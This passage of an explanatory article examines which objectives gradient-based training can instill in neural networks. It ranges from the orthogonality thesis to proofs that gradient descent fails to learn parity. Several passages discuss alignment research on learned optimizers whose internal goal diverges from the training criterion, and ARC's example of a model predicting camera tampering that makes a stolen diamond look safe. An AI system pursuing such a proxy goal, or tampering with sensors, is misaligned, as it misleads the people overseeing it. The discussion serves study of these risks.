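# Limits on which objectives gradient-based training can instill in neural networks

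## What it means for training to instill an objective

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. Engineers start with random weights and run an algorithm called gradient descent, which repeatedly changes them a little in a direction that improves a numerical measure of performance. Most of today's AI systems are trained this way, and some behave as if they had goals, such as winning a game, repairing software or booking a flight. A network could in principle have many different goals. Researchers who study the limits of gradient-based training want to know which of these goals the procedure can produce and what stops it from producing the others.

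Behind that question lies an older one from the philosophy of AI: whether a system's intelligence restricts its goals at all.

### The orthogonality thesis

The best-known view of how intelligence limits an agent's goals is the orthogonality thesis. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argues that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal the agent pursues for its own sake. One of his examples is an AI whose only goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. He allows a few weak constraints. A very unintelligent system may be unable to have a complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

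Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean only skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon have objected that a generally intelligent machine would also reason about ethics, and would therefore drop a silly goal. Häggström (2021) replies in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* that an agent can judge a change of goal only by its present goal, and that changing will usually be worse by that standard.

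Armstrong (2013), in *General Purpose Intelligence*, concedes that the orthogonality thesis is false if read literally, and defends a narrower version. He excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence ("I want to be much less efficient!") and goals too unwieldy to use, such as one that takes five planets' worth of material to write down. He claims that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any other final goal. For the purely theoretical case, he argues that any measurable goal can be paired with a reward signal, and that plugging this signal into AIXI (an idealised, uncomputable agent that maximises whatever reward it receives) gives an extremely capable agent with that goal.

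None of this concerns a particular way of making agents. Armstrong does mention training. He points out that anyone who denies that a capable agent with goal G can exist must also hold that no pattern of reinforcement learning could ever produce one. That is correct, but the converse doesn't follow, because such an agent might be possible even if no feasible training run would produce it. Armstrong discusses a closely related claim, which he calls "Incompleteness", that no superintelligence of human design could have goals from certain large categories. He grants that his arguments work less well against it. Bostrom similarly notes in a footnote that just because a superintelligence could logically have some goal doesn't mean it would be practically easy to give it that goal.

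Yudkowsky's *Orthogonality Thesis* is the most explicit about scope. The thesis asserts that at least one suitable agent exists somewhere in the whole space of designs, not that it holds for every architecture or method of construction. His example is AIXI-tl, a version of AIXI with bounded computing time. Its goals can only be direct functions of its sensory data, so making it care about creating large diamonds in the world would not be easy. He also reports, with some hesitation about the wording, a suggestion from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano that only some goals may prove stable in powerful real systems, perhaps because internal retraining can adequately supervise only functions of sense data. Christiano did not think this the most likely outcome, but it is the closest thing in this literature to a limit that comes from training.

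*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) distinguishes a strong thesis, that nearly every pairing of intelligence and goal is compatible with any given environment, from a weak one, that each pairing is compatible with at least one environment. The same distinction can be applied to training by replacing "environment" with "training procedure". The weak thesis is then trivially true, since one could start from weights that already embody the goal and leave training nothing to do. The disagreement is over the strong thesis, that a given, ordinary procedure can reach nearly any goal.

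Writers on both sides have conflated these claims. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* points out that *orthogonal* suggests "uncorrelated" to a statistician, which would be a claim about likelihood. Yudkowsky agreed, in a 2016 comment on the economics site Econlib, that only probabilities matter in the argument about AI risk, not bare possibility. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) makes a careful claim about trained systems, that being very capable after training does not guarantee any particular final goal. This could be true even if training can reach only a small fraction of all goals.

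Some recent objections to the thesis make better sense as claims about that fraction. According to *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), paperclip-maximising machines are highly unrealistic because intelligence is value-laden, in that what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive. *Orthogonality is expensive* argues that fully separating goals from intelligence in general would take prohibitive resources, and that real architectures will compromise. If right, both arguments would make the sand-counter harder to arrive at, but neither shows that it is impossible.

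### Objectives, and a robot in a vault

Here, an objective is a function U that assigns a score to each outcome, or to each whole history of events. A system with objective U acts to make the score high. The scale and zero point of U do not matter, so U and 2U + 3 are the same objective. The system does not have to contain anything that resembles the formula for U. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) separate the form of a goal representation from its content and ask when two different representations capture the same behaviour.

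Suppose a robot guards a vault. There are n switches on the wall, each on (1) or off (0), and a camera points at a diamond. Here are three objectives the robot could have.

- **Goal A:** most of the switches are on. The score is 1 if x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ is greater than n/2, and 0 otherwise.
- **Goal B:** an odd number of the switches in a hidden subset S are on. The score is the remainder when the sum of xᵢ over S is divided by 2. Nobody tells the robot which switches belong to S.
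- **Goal C:** the diamond is really in the vault, whatever the camera shows. The score is 1 if the diamond is there and 0 if it is not, and the camera image appears nowhere in the formula.

The diamond example comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), whose first technical report was about getting an AI system to reveal what it has represented about the world. In the version in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a model predicts very accurately what a set of cameras will see over the next hour. It is hard to distinguish cases where the model predicts that the diamond will stay put from cases where it predicts that someone will tamper with the cameras so that the diamond only appears to stay put.

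How hard an objective is to pursue depends on the situation as well as on the formula. If the robot can set every switch, goal B takes almost no skill, because the robot can find one winning pattern by chance and repeat it every night without working out which switches count. If instead the switches start each night in a random pattern and the robot has time to flip only one, it has to know whether the pattern is odd or even on S. A robot that cannot compute this succeeds half the time. A result about how hard a function is to learn is therefore relevant to a goal only where pursuing the goal requires computing the function.

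### Three senses of having an objective

The robot with the memorised pattern raises an awkward question. Does it have goal B?

In one sense, a system has an objective U if its behaviour fits U. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) makes this sense exact by measuring how much better one can predict a system's choices by supposing that it optimises U, perhaps imperfectly, than by pure chance. For example, suppose a mouse must go left or right to reach some cheese. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2, the maximum for a single two-way choice). One that does so 80% of the time scores 0.19, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as predictable from the cheese's location. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues note that one could attach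 a minus sign to the score in such cases.

Requiring only that a system's behaviour fit an objective is a loose standard, since even a bottle cap perfectly fits the objective of behaving like a bottle cap (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019, *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*). Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that watching a mouse seek cheese may never settle whether it is after this cheese, any cheese, or an end to hunger. They conclude that goal-directedness is only a measure of how well a formal model fits a system, not an objective property. That seems to go further than the examples warrant. If an engineer specifies U in advance, along with the new situations in which it should hold, then whether the behaviour in those situations scores well on U is a matter of fact. But they are right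 that behaviour cannot distinguish between two objectives that agree in every situation observed so far.

The stricter sense requires an internal evaluator, a part of the network that scores candidate actions or plans, and the network's output must depend on those scores. Hubinger and colleagues reserve the word *optimizer* for systems that search in this way, and they distinguish the criterion inside the network from the criterion that training used to select the network. In their example, an agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, it may head for the doors or the red objects, depending on which criterion it learned. An objective therefore counts as *instilled* only if the system pursues it in new situations as well as in training.

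Evidence that such evaluators arise without being designed in comes largely from small systems. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents signs of search-like planning in a network trained on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto marked squares, even though its designers had built in no planner. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) identifies activations in a Sokoban network that work somewhat like a value function, a running estimate of how good each move is. The training reward deducted 0.1 for every step, but these activations do not reflect the length of the plan. This mismatch is harmless in Sokoban, but if the activations are read as values, it is a direct observation of a network whose internal scoring differs from the score it was trained on. The paper itself describes the activations only as resembling values.

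A system can also have an objective by following a description of it. Language agents, which are programs built around a language model, store their plans and aims as text, and *AI Wellbeing* (2025) remarks that their language of thought is English. An agent told to keep an odd number of switches 3, 17 and 40 on may do so today and pursue something else tomorrow if its instructions change. Training has instilled a general habit of following instructions, and the prompt supplies the particular objective. The instruction also specifies the subset S, which was the difficult part of goal B.

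### How training works

Training begins with a *loss*, a number that measures how far the network's outputs fall short of what the engineers want, averaged over many examples. The *gradient* is a list of slopes, one for each weight: how much the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly. Gradient descent moves every weight a small step against its slope. If w stands for all the weights, L for the loss and η for the step size, one update is

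w ← w − η∇L(w).

Computing the slopes over all the data for every step would be slow, so *stochastic gradient descent* (SGD) estimates them from a new small random batch of examples each time. The estimates are noisy but quick to compute.

Language models usually go through several rounds of training. In *pretraining*, the model predicts the next word, or piece of a word, in a very large body of text, and the loss is high when it gave the actual next word a low probability. *Fine-tuning* continues from those weights on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as good answers to questions. In *reinforcement learning*, the model acts without being given correct answers, a reward function scores the result, and the algorithm changes the weights to make the actions that preceded high reward more probable. The reward affects the network only through these changes. No step copies the reward function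 into the network, and Hubinger and colleagues stress that the network's outputs no longer depend on it once training stops.

Many of the limits depend on how the number of steps needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size, n. The growth is *polynomial* if the number of steps grows like a fixed power of n, and *exponential* if it multiplies by a fixed factor each time n goes up by one. For 100 switches, n³ is a million and 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰. At a billion steps a second, the first takes a thousandth of a second and the second takes about 40 trillion years, a gap too large for faster hardware to close.

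### Four places where training can fail

Whether training can instill a given objective depends on four questions, and a "no" to any of them means it cannot.

The network must be able to represent the objective, meaning that some setting of its weights produces the right behaviour. Goals A and B both have short formulas that small networks can compute. An objective that gave each of the 2¹⁰⁰ switch patterns its own arbitrary score would need more storage than any network could have. Armstrong's exclusion of unwieldy goals already covers this case.

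The training signal may not distinguish the intended objective from others. If the door is red in every training maze, adding more such mazes cannot separate "reach the door" from "reach something red". Goal C has the same problem if the reward depends on the camera, because a robot that protects the diamond and a robot that protects the camera's picture of it earn the same reward.

A training signal may distinguish two objectives given unlimited data but not given the data available. Suppose most switches should be on except during a fire drill, and drills happen on one night in ten thousand. Unlimited training would teach the exception, but a robot that trains for a thousand nights will probably never encounter a drill.

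*Does gradient descent find it?* Gradient descent may never reach suitable weights, even if they exist and the training data is ample and unambiguous. For goal B, slightly more than n labelled patterns are usually enough to identify S. But this odd-or-even property, called parity, is the standard example of a function that gradient descent from random weights fails to learn once S is large, because the gradients are almost the same whichever subset is the right one.

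## Functions a network can represent but training does not find

The parity network that gradient descent fails to find can be small. With 101 neurons, it can compute without error whether an odd or even number of 100 switches are on, and a person could write down its weights by hand.

### Universal approximation

The best-known result about representation is the universal approximation theorem, which George Cybenko proved in 1989 for one common type of network. According to the theorem, for any continuous function on a closed, bounded region and any error tolerance, however small, some network with a single hidden layer (one row of neurons between input and output) matches the function to within that tolerance everywhere in the region.

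The universal approximation theorem is only a claim that suitable weights exist, though people sometimes cite it as proof that neural networks can learn anything. The number of neurons required may grow exponentially with the number of inputs. Cybenko's proof is also by contradiction, so it provides neither the weights nor a way to find them. After presenting the theorem, Beneventano asks "Can we find them?" in *Training Neural Networks*, a set of MIT lecture slides.

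### A parity network written by hand

Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, write out a network that computes parity, so no search is needed to find one. It uses ReLU neurons. Each neuron adds up its weighted inputs and a constant to get a total z, then outputs [z]₊, which is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise.

Write each switch as −1 if it is on and +1 if it is off, and let s be the sum over the switches in S. The network is

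N(x) = [|S| + 1 − s]₊ + Σⱼ 4j(−1)ʲ [|S| + 1 − 2j − s]₊, with j running from 1 to |S|.

It should output −1 when an odd number of the switches in S are on, and +1 otherwise. With three switches in S there are four neurons:

| Switches on | s | [4 − s]₊ | −4[2 − s]₊ | 8[−s]₊ | −12[−2 − s]₊ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | −4 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 2 | −1 | 5 | −12 | 8 | 0 | 1 |
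| 3 | −3 | 7 | −20 | 24 | −12 | −1 |

The first neuron's output rises in a straight line as more switches turn on. Each additional neuron becomes active one switch later than the previous one and reverses the line's direction, which produces a zigzag. For |S| switches, the network needs |S| + 1 neurons, and the norm of its weights (the square root of the sum of their squares) is at most 6|S|^1.5. For 100 switches, that limit is 6,000 for a network with roughly ten thousand weights.

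Shoshani and Shamir include this network to rule out an excuse. They go on to prove that noisy gradient descent from random weights makes almost no progress on parity in networks of this type unless the number of steps, or some other setting such as the width, is exponential in |S|, because the gradient carries almost no information about the target. Since the right weights exist and are of modest size, the failure must lie in the search. (Their proof covers a simple loss that rewards correlation with the target. For squared error they could prove it only for a single neuron.)

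### Compiling a program into weights

Writing weights by hand is harder for a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. A transformer reads a sequence of tokens, which can be words but here are bits. In each layer, an operation called attention computes, for every position, a weighted average of information from other positions, and a small ordinary network then processes the result. A layer can compute several of these averages in parallel, each with a separate attention *head*.

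In 2021 Weiss and colleagues introduced RASP, a small programming language whose operations match what transformer layers do. For each position, a program selects which positions to read from and combines their values. It can also apply functions position by position. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) shows that a simple RASP program computes parity correctly at every input length.

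Lindner and colleagues then built *Tracr* (2023), a compiler that turns RASP programs into the weights of a standard transformer. It converts the selection rules into attention matrices and stores functions with finitely many inputs as lookup tables (*Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability*, 2024). Its purpose is to test tools that try to explain what networks are doing, since a compiled model comes with a known correct explanation (*Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks*, 2024).

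Compiled networks do not look much like trained ones. According to *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), they use only hard attention, which picks out positions outright instead of spreading weight over many, and they often have more layers than they need. When Weiss and colleagues trained transformers on tasks for which they had RASP programs, the trained attention patterns matched those of the programs to varying degrees, and only partly for reversing a string. So even when training solves a task, it may not find the solution a programmer would have written.

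Researchers have also directly designed transformers that compute parity. Chiang and Cholak published a two-layer design in 2022, but its position codes (the numbers that mark where each token stands) depend on the length of the whole input. Later designs had other unrealistic features. In *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers*, Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026) give a four-layer design without any of these features. If the input contains c ones, the network directs nearly all of its attention to position c, where the position code holds +1 if c is even and −1 if c is odd. This precision is hard to achieve, and the position codes include the tenth power of the position, so the hundredth token carries the number 10²⁰. Kozachinskiy and colleagues prove that these weights exist but do not try to train a network to reach them.

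They also prove that no one-layer transformer can compute parity at all input lengths. Rajaraman, Sundaram and Tesfaye (2026), in *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention*, give an exact count for a single layer with attention only: k heads can compute the parity of k bits, and k − 1 heads cannot, even with unlimited numerical precision. In the proof that k − 1 heads are too few, each head's output is a fraction whose numerator and denominator are sums of terms that depend on one bit each. Putting k − 1 such fractions over a common denominator gives a numerator that is a sum of products of k − 1 terms, so each product does not depend on at least one of the k bits. The proof then adds up this numerator over all inputs, with a plus sign for inputs of even parity and a minus sign for inputs of odd parity. Flipping a bit that a product does not depend on leaves the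 product unchanged but reverses its sign in the total, so the total is zero, which would be impossible if the layer computed parity.

Adding heads or layers removes this limit on representation, but the limit on training is much harder to remove.

### Why trained transformers miss these solutions

Hahn and Rofin explain the difficulty through *sensitivity*. A function's sensitivity at a given input is the number of bits that would each change the output if flipped alone. The parity of n bits has sensitivity n at every input. For Goal A, having most switches on, the average sensitivity over all inputs grows only like √n, because at many inputs no single flip changes the output, such as when 70 of 100 switches are on.

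Transformers have difficulty with highly sensitive functions, whose output can change completely when one input bit flips, because attention averages its inputs. Flipping one bit among n moves an average by only about 1/n, so a later step must magnify that difference. In a standard transformer, layer normalization can do this because it divides the numbers at each position by a measure of their spread. Dividing by a spread close to zero magnifies the difference enormously, but the spread stays that small only while the weights cancel almost exactly, and a slight change to the weights breaks the cancellation.

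Hahn and Rofin turn this into a theorem about the mean squared change in a transformer's outputs when its weights move a tiny distance in a random direction. If the outputs are +1 and −1 and a sufficiently wide transformer computes parity, this change is about 1 on very long inputs, however small the distance. That equals the error from always answering 0. The solutions are therefore isolated points, and nearly all of their neighbours compute functions that are much less sensitive to the input. Chiang and Cholak had already noticed such fragility in a network they built by hand.

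Hahn and Rofin's experiments fit the theorem. They trained small transformers on inputs of 4 to 30 bits and measured this fragility, which they call sharpness. It rose steadily with input length for parity, and was orders of magnitude lower for majority and for copying the first bit. In 39 successful runs on 25-bit parity, sharpness rose sharply when the loss fell to zero. A transformer can therefore sometimes learn parity at 25 bits, but Hahn and Rofin discarded the runs that did not converge, so the failure rate cannot be calculated from these results. They also stress that their theorem concerns very long inputs and the shape of the loss, not the path that training takes.

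In a follow-up co-written with Hahn, *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026) prove that the weights that compute parity at all long input lengths have measure zero, so a random draw has zero probability of landing on them. They call such functions provably unlearnable, which I think overstates what the theorem means in practice. The theorem also covers copying the first bit, which their transformers learn reliably at moderate lengths. It guarantees eventual failure on long enough inputs, but it doesn't establish whether a robot with 50 switches will learn goal B.

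*A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (Lintilhac and Shaikh, 2026) approaches the problem through curvature, meaning how steeply the loss bends upward around a solution. It constructs transformers for functions that are sums of ω parities over D bits each, and shows that the curvature at these solutions is at most of order ωD³, so doubling D can multiply the bound by eight. It then derives a guarantee, which weakens as D grows, of good performance on new inputs for an idealized learner that fits the training data with weights and curvature no greater than the construction's. An upper bound on one construction does not show that every solution must be sharp, but Hahn and Rofin's theorem shows this for long inputs. When training succeeded, it found flatter solutions than the hand-built one, with weights and curvature lower by roughly a factor of a hundred.

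### Flat saddles instead of bad minima

People often explain failed training by saying that gradient descent got stuck in a bad local minimum, a point where every small change to the weights makes the loss worse even though much better weights exist elsewhere. If this were why parity is hard to learn, we would expect to find such minima in any model that can represent parity but fails to learn it.

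Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*, found that this expectation fails for a *tree tensor network*, which is a tree of small tables of weights. Suppose each bit enters as a pair of numbers, (1, 0) for zero and (0, 1) for one. Each node receives a pair from each of its two children, multiplies each entry of one pair by each entry of the other, and uses the weights in its table to sum the products into a new pair. If every table encodes "odd if exactly one child is odd", the top of the tree outputs the parity of all the bits. Such trees can represent parity on any subset of the inputs, so the proof that gradient descent cannot learn every parity in polynomial time applies to them too.

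Yet they have no bad local minima among *minimum-norm* weights, meaning weights for which no smaller set computes the same function. Furman and colleagues prove that every such local minimum is global, with zero loss. The minimum-norm condition is fairly mild, because training that starts at a minimum-norm point and takes infinitesimally small steps stays at such points throughout. Even without the condition, any weights with nonzero loss can be changed continuously to reach a lower loss without the loss ever rising along the way. Furman and colleagues checked the main theorem in Lean, a program that verifies proofs.

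That leaves saddle points, where the slope is zero but some direction leads down. If every entry in every table is ½, the tree outputs (½, ½) for every input, which is a pure guess. Furman and colleagues show that this point is a saddle of order at least n/2, so moving a small distance r away can lower the loss by at most a constant times r^(n/2 + 1). For 64 bits, the exponent is 33. Ignoring constants, moving a distance of 0.1 from an ordinary saddle might lower the loss by about 0.01, while moving the same distance from this one lowers it by at most about 10⁻³³.

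The output has no correlation with parity unless it depends on all 64 bits. If even one of the 32 nodes at the bottom of the tree still ignores its inputs, the network does no better than guessing. All 32 nodes must therefore change, so the improvement contains a product of at least 32 small numbers.

So a descending path always exists, but its slope can be too shallow for training to follow. Restarting from new random weights makes sense if the problem is a few local minima, since some starts will avoid them. It helps much less if the loss is nearly flat around almost every starting point, as Shoshani and Shamir's analysis implies for their networks. This flatness is also compatible with Hahn and Rofin's sharp solutions, because a loss landscape can be flat almost everywhere and still contain a narrow, steep-sided minimum.

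The result refutes the inference that if gradient descent can't learn a function, bad local minima must be in the way. Ordinary nonlinear networks can still have bad local minima, and Furman and colleagues show that they can occur when the result's assumptions are dropped. They suggest that saddles like this one cause the difficulty with parity, but they do not prove that training on parity passes close to this saddle.

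### What hand-written weights show about goals

An engineer could compile a parity evaluator into a network and attach a planner that chooses the action the evaluator scores highest. The resulting robot would have goal B even in the strict sense. It would confirm the weak orthogonality thesis for this goal, but it would not be evidence about whether training on rewards for goal B produces such a robot.

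Few goals that people care about resemble parity, where every detail matters in every situation, so the difficulty of learning parity does not imply that most interesting goals are out of reach. Whether a vault door is locked, for example, does not depend on the colour of the carpet. Checking a mathematical proof also has low average sensitivity. One wrong symbol can ruin a valid proof, but most strings of symbols are invalid and stay invalid after any single change. Low sensitivity is no guarantee that training will find a function, however, and Kövér and colleagues leave open whether functions with many insensitive inputs are always learnable.

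The engineer can also combine hand-written weights with trained ones, which is one of several ways that special starting weights change what training can reach. If she knows which switches belong to S, she can install the parity network, freeze it and train only the rest of the robot to act on its output. The finished robot might well pursue goal B, but the engineer would have supplied the difficult part, the parity computation, by hand.

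## Parity, cryptographic functions and the statistical query bound

If the engineer does not know which switches belong to S, training has to identify them from examples, each a switch pattern labeled "odd" or "even". With 40 switches, about 50 examples contain enough information to identify S. Gradient descent on full averages would need about a trillion examples, because averaging hides nearly all of that information.

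### Learning from averages

In 1998, Michael Kearns described a model in which the learner sees only averages over the data, never individual examples. The learner asks *statistical queries*, each consisting of a function of one labelled example, with values between −1 and 1, and a tolerance τ. The reply is some number within τ of the function's average over all the data. For the vault, the learner might ask for the fraction of patterns in which switch 7 is on and the label is odd. With a tolerance of 0.01, the reply is correct to within one percentage point. Anyone with real examples can produce such a reply by averaging the function over roughly 1/τ² of them, or 10,000 in this case.

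Reyzin (2020) explains in *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* that Kearns wanted algorithms that tolerate wrong labels. If one label in ten is wrong at random, every average shifts by an amount the learner can calculate and undo. So any class of functions that can be learned efficiently from statistical queries can also be learned efficiently from noisy examples.

The loss is an average over the examples, so its gradient is a list of such averages, one slope for each weight. For given weights, each example's contribution to a slope depends only on its pattern and label, so each slope is, after rescaling, a single statistical query. Some definitions allow only yes-or-no queries, but *Computationally Efficient Replicable Learning of Parities and Applications* (2026) allows any value between 0 and 1, which fits gradients better. Training a network with a million weights takes a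 million queries per step. Gradient descent that uses all the data at each step, with limited numerical precision, is therefore a statistical query algorithm and cannot learn anything that is beyond all such algorithms.

Kearns proved that no efficient statistical query algorithm can learn the class of all parities over n switches. "Efficient" here means that the number of queries and 1/τ both grow at most polynomially with n. The proof doesn't rely on any unproven assumptions about computation.

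In 1994 Avrim Blum and colleagues introduced a general measure of how hard a class of functions is to learn from statistical queries. For two functions with outputs +1 and −1, the *correlation* is the average of their product. It is 1 if they always agree and 0 if they agree half the time. The *statistical query dimension* of a class is the largest d for which it contains d functions whose pairwise correlations are all between −1/d and 1/d. A learner with tolerance τ needs at least (dτ² − 1)/2 queries. The parities over n switches have dimension 2ⁿ, the largest possible for a class of that size.

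### Why the gradient barely depends on the target

The proof is short, and nearly all of it follows. As before, we write each switch as −1 if it is on and +1 if it is off. The parity of a subset S, written χ_S, is then the product of its switches, which is −1 if an odd number of them are on and +1 if an even number are.

When the parities of two different subsets, S and T, are multiplied, any switch in both subsets cancels because its square is 1. The product is therefore the parity of the switches that belong to exactly one subset. There is at least one such switch, and flipping it reverses the sign of the product, so the product averages zero over random patterns. Any two different parities are therefore uncorrelated, or *orthogonal*.

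Now take any function g of the switches whose average square is at most 1. It has one value for each of the 2ⁿ patterns, so we can picture it as an arrow in a space with 2ⁿ dimensions. The parities are 2ⁿ arrows of length 1 at right angles to one another, and the correlation of g with each parity is the length of its shadow along that arrow. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared shadows add up to the squared length of g:

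Σ_S (E[g χ_S])² = E[g²] ≤ 1,

where E stands for the average over random patterns. There are 2ⁿ terms in the sum, so on average each is at most 2⁻ⁿ. Goal A with three switches is a small example. Majority on three switches equals ½(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃), so its correlation is ½ or −½ with four of the eight parities and 0 with the rest. The squares add up to 1 and average 1/8.

To apply this to training, let p(x) be the network's output and take the loss ½(p − χ_S)². The slope for weight wⱼ is

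E[p gⱼ] − E[χ_S gⱼ],

where gⱼ is the rate at which the output changes as wⱼ rises. The subset S does not appear in the first average. Everything that the slope reveals about S is in the second average, which is the correlation of χ_S with gⱼ. Averaged over all possible subsets, its square is at most E[gⱼ²]/2ⁿ. Adding up over all the weights gives the theorem that Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, proved:

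variance of the gradient ≤ G²/2ⁿ.

The variance measures how much the gradient changes from one possible S to another, and G² is the average of Σ gⱼ², which sets the gradient's scale. The theorem holds for every architecture and every setting of the weights. A wider or deeper network can raise G, but G would have to grow exponentially to offset the 2ⁿ. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove the same bound for common classification losses.

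The same sum gives a version of Kearns's theorem. Any statistical query splits into a part that does not depend on S and a correlation between χ_S and some function no larger than 1. At most 1/τ² parities can have a correlation larger than τ with that function. If the reply gives only the part that does not depend on S, it is within tolerance for every other parity, so one query eliminates at most 1/τ² candidates. With τ = 0.001, each query eliminates at most a million candidates. For 100 switches there are about 10³⁰ candidates, so eliminating them takes about 10²⁴ queries.

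### Forty switches

Suppose the robot has goal B with n = 40 and any of the 2⁴⁰ subsets could be S. The part of the gradient that depends on S is typically at most G/2²⁰, about a millionth of the gradient's scale. A gradient computed from m random patterns also contains sampling noise, which shrinks only as 1/√m. Reducing the noise to a millionth takes about 10¹² patterns, or about three billion years at one pattern a night. That is close to the total number of patterns 40 switches can have, about 1.1 × 10¹², so the robot could instead memorise the correct label for each one.

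Gaussian elimination, the school method for solving simultaneous equations, needs only about 40 patterns. Let sᵢ be 1 if switch i belongs to S and 0 if it does not. Each labelled pattern is then an equation about which sums of the sᵢ are odd. With three switches, for example, the robot might observe the following:

- Switches 1 and 2 on, label odd: s₁ + s₂ is odd.
- Switches 2 and 3 on, label odd: s₂ + s₃ is odd.
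- All three on, label even: s₁ + s₂ + s₃ is even.

Subtracting the first equation from the third shows that s₃ is odd, so s₃ = 1. The second equation then gives s₂ = 0, and the first gives s₁ = 1. The subset is switches 1 and 3.

With 40 switches, 40 random patterns determine S a little under a third of the time, because some of the equations are usually redundant. Fifty patterns determine it more than 99.9% of the time. Abbe and Sandon (2018) point out in *Provable limitations of deep learning* that, for n switches, n plus a small multiple of log n examples are enough.

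Elimination succeeds because it keeps the individual examples and combines them exactly. Any one example halves the number of candidates, but an average over many random examples looks almost the same for every S. (A specially constructed network that trains on one example at a time can escape the bound, since it never averages.)

### Three switches out of fifty

The outlook is much better if the engineer knows that S contains only three switches. With 50 switches, there are 50 × 49 × 48 / 6 = 19,600 possible subsets, and the derivation is the same with 19,600 in place of 2ⁿ. The informative part of the gradient can then be as large as 1/140 of the gradient's scale. About 20,000 patterns, a small data set by current standards, reduce the sampling noise to that level.

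So the number of switches in S matters far more than the number on the wall. If S contains ten of the 50 switches, there are about ten billion candidates, and the same calculation gives about ten billion patterns. With n switches on the wall and k in S, the number of candidates grows roughly like nᵏ, which is polynomial in n for any fixed k.

These figures are upper limits on the signal. A given network may get a weaker signal, because its output may hardly respond to combinations of three switches. Whether networks learn such sparse parities depends on how their internal features develop.

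### Experiments and cross-predictability

In 2017, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained a small network on random parities. Its one hidden layer had ten ReLU neurons for each input bit, more than enough to represent every parity. After a fixed number of training steps, accuracy fell as the number of bits rose. At around 30 bits, the network did no better than guessing after any reasonable training time. By the variance bound, the informative part of the gradient at 30 bits is at most about 1/33,000 of its scale. Each additional bit doubles the number of examples required, so although hardware has improved a great deal since 2017, a thousand times more data would raise the limit by only about ten bits.

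Abbe and Sandon found a different failure when they trained a network on pictures of a 13 × 13 grid. Each of the 169 squares was black or white at random, and the label was the parity of the number of black squares. The network learned all 1,000 training pictures but did no better than chance on new ones. If the label had been the parity of an unknown subset of the squares, Gaussian elimination could have identified the subset from about 180 pictures. A vault robot trained this way would earn full reward on the patterns it had practised but fail half the time on new ones, so training would not have instilled goal B.

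Kearns's model is stricter than real training in that the replies to queries may be wrong in the least helpful way possible, whereas rounding and sampling errors are more or less random. Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, prove a limit that needs only random errors. It depends on the *cross-predictability* (CP) of a class of targets, which is the average squared correlation between two targets drawn at random from the class. For the class of all parities, the correlation is 1 if the two draws coincide and 0 otherwise, so CP = 2⁻ⁿ. For parities of three switches out of 50, CP is 1/19,600.

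They show that a network trained by noisy gradient descent has an error rate of at least

½ − (J/σ)(1/m + CP)^¼.

Here m is the number of examples in each batch, and σ is the size of the random noise in each update. J, the *junk flow*, is the total size of the gradient steps when the same network trains on random labels. If a training run has polynomial size and its noise is at least inverse-polynomial, J/σ is at most polynomial. So if the batches are also large and CP shrinks faster than any inverse polynomial, the trained network does no better than guessing, which has an error rate of ½.

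The exponent ¼ makes this inequality weak for small problems. With 40 switches and very large batches, the last factor is about 0.001, so the bound becomes vacuous once J/σ reaches about 500, which could easily happen in a long run with little noise. With 100 switches, the factor is about 3 × 10⁻⁸, and J/σ would have to reach the tens of millions for the same to happen.

The signal also vanishes for some targets with continuous inputs. *Distribution-Specific Hardness of Learning Neural Networks* (Shamir, 2016) proved this for targets that apply a periodic function, such as a cosine, to a weighted sum of the inputs with unknown weights. If those weights are large enough for the target to go through many cycles, the gradient is almost the same whatever the weights are, even when the inputs follow a smooth bell curve. Small networks can represent these targets too. As with the tree tensor networks,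 the loss can be nearly flat without any bad local minima, and Shamir notes that it may have no saddle points either.

### Targets that are hard for every efficient learner

Gaussian elimination can solve parity efficiently, so parity is hard only for a certain kind of learner. There are other targets that, as far as anyone knows, no efficient algorithm can learn.

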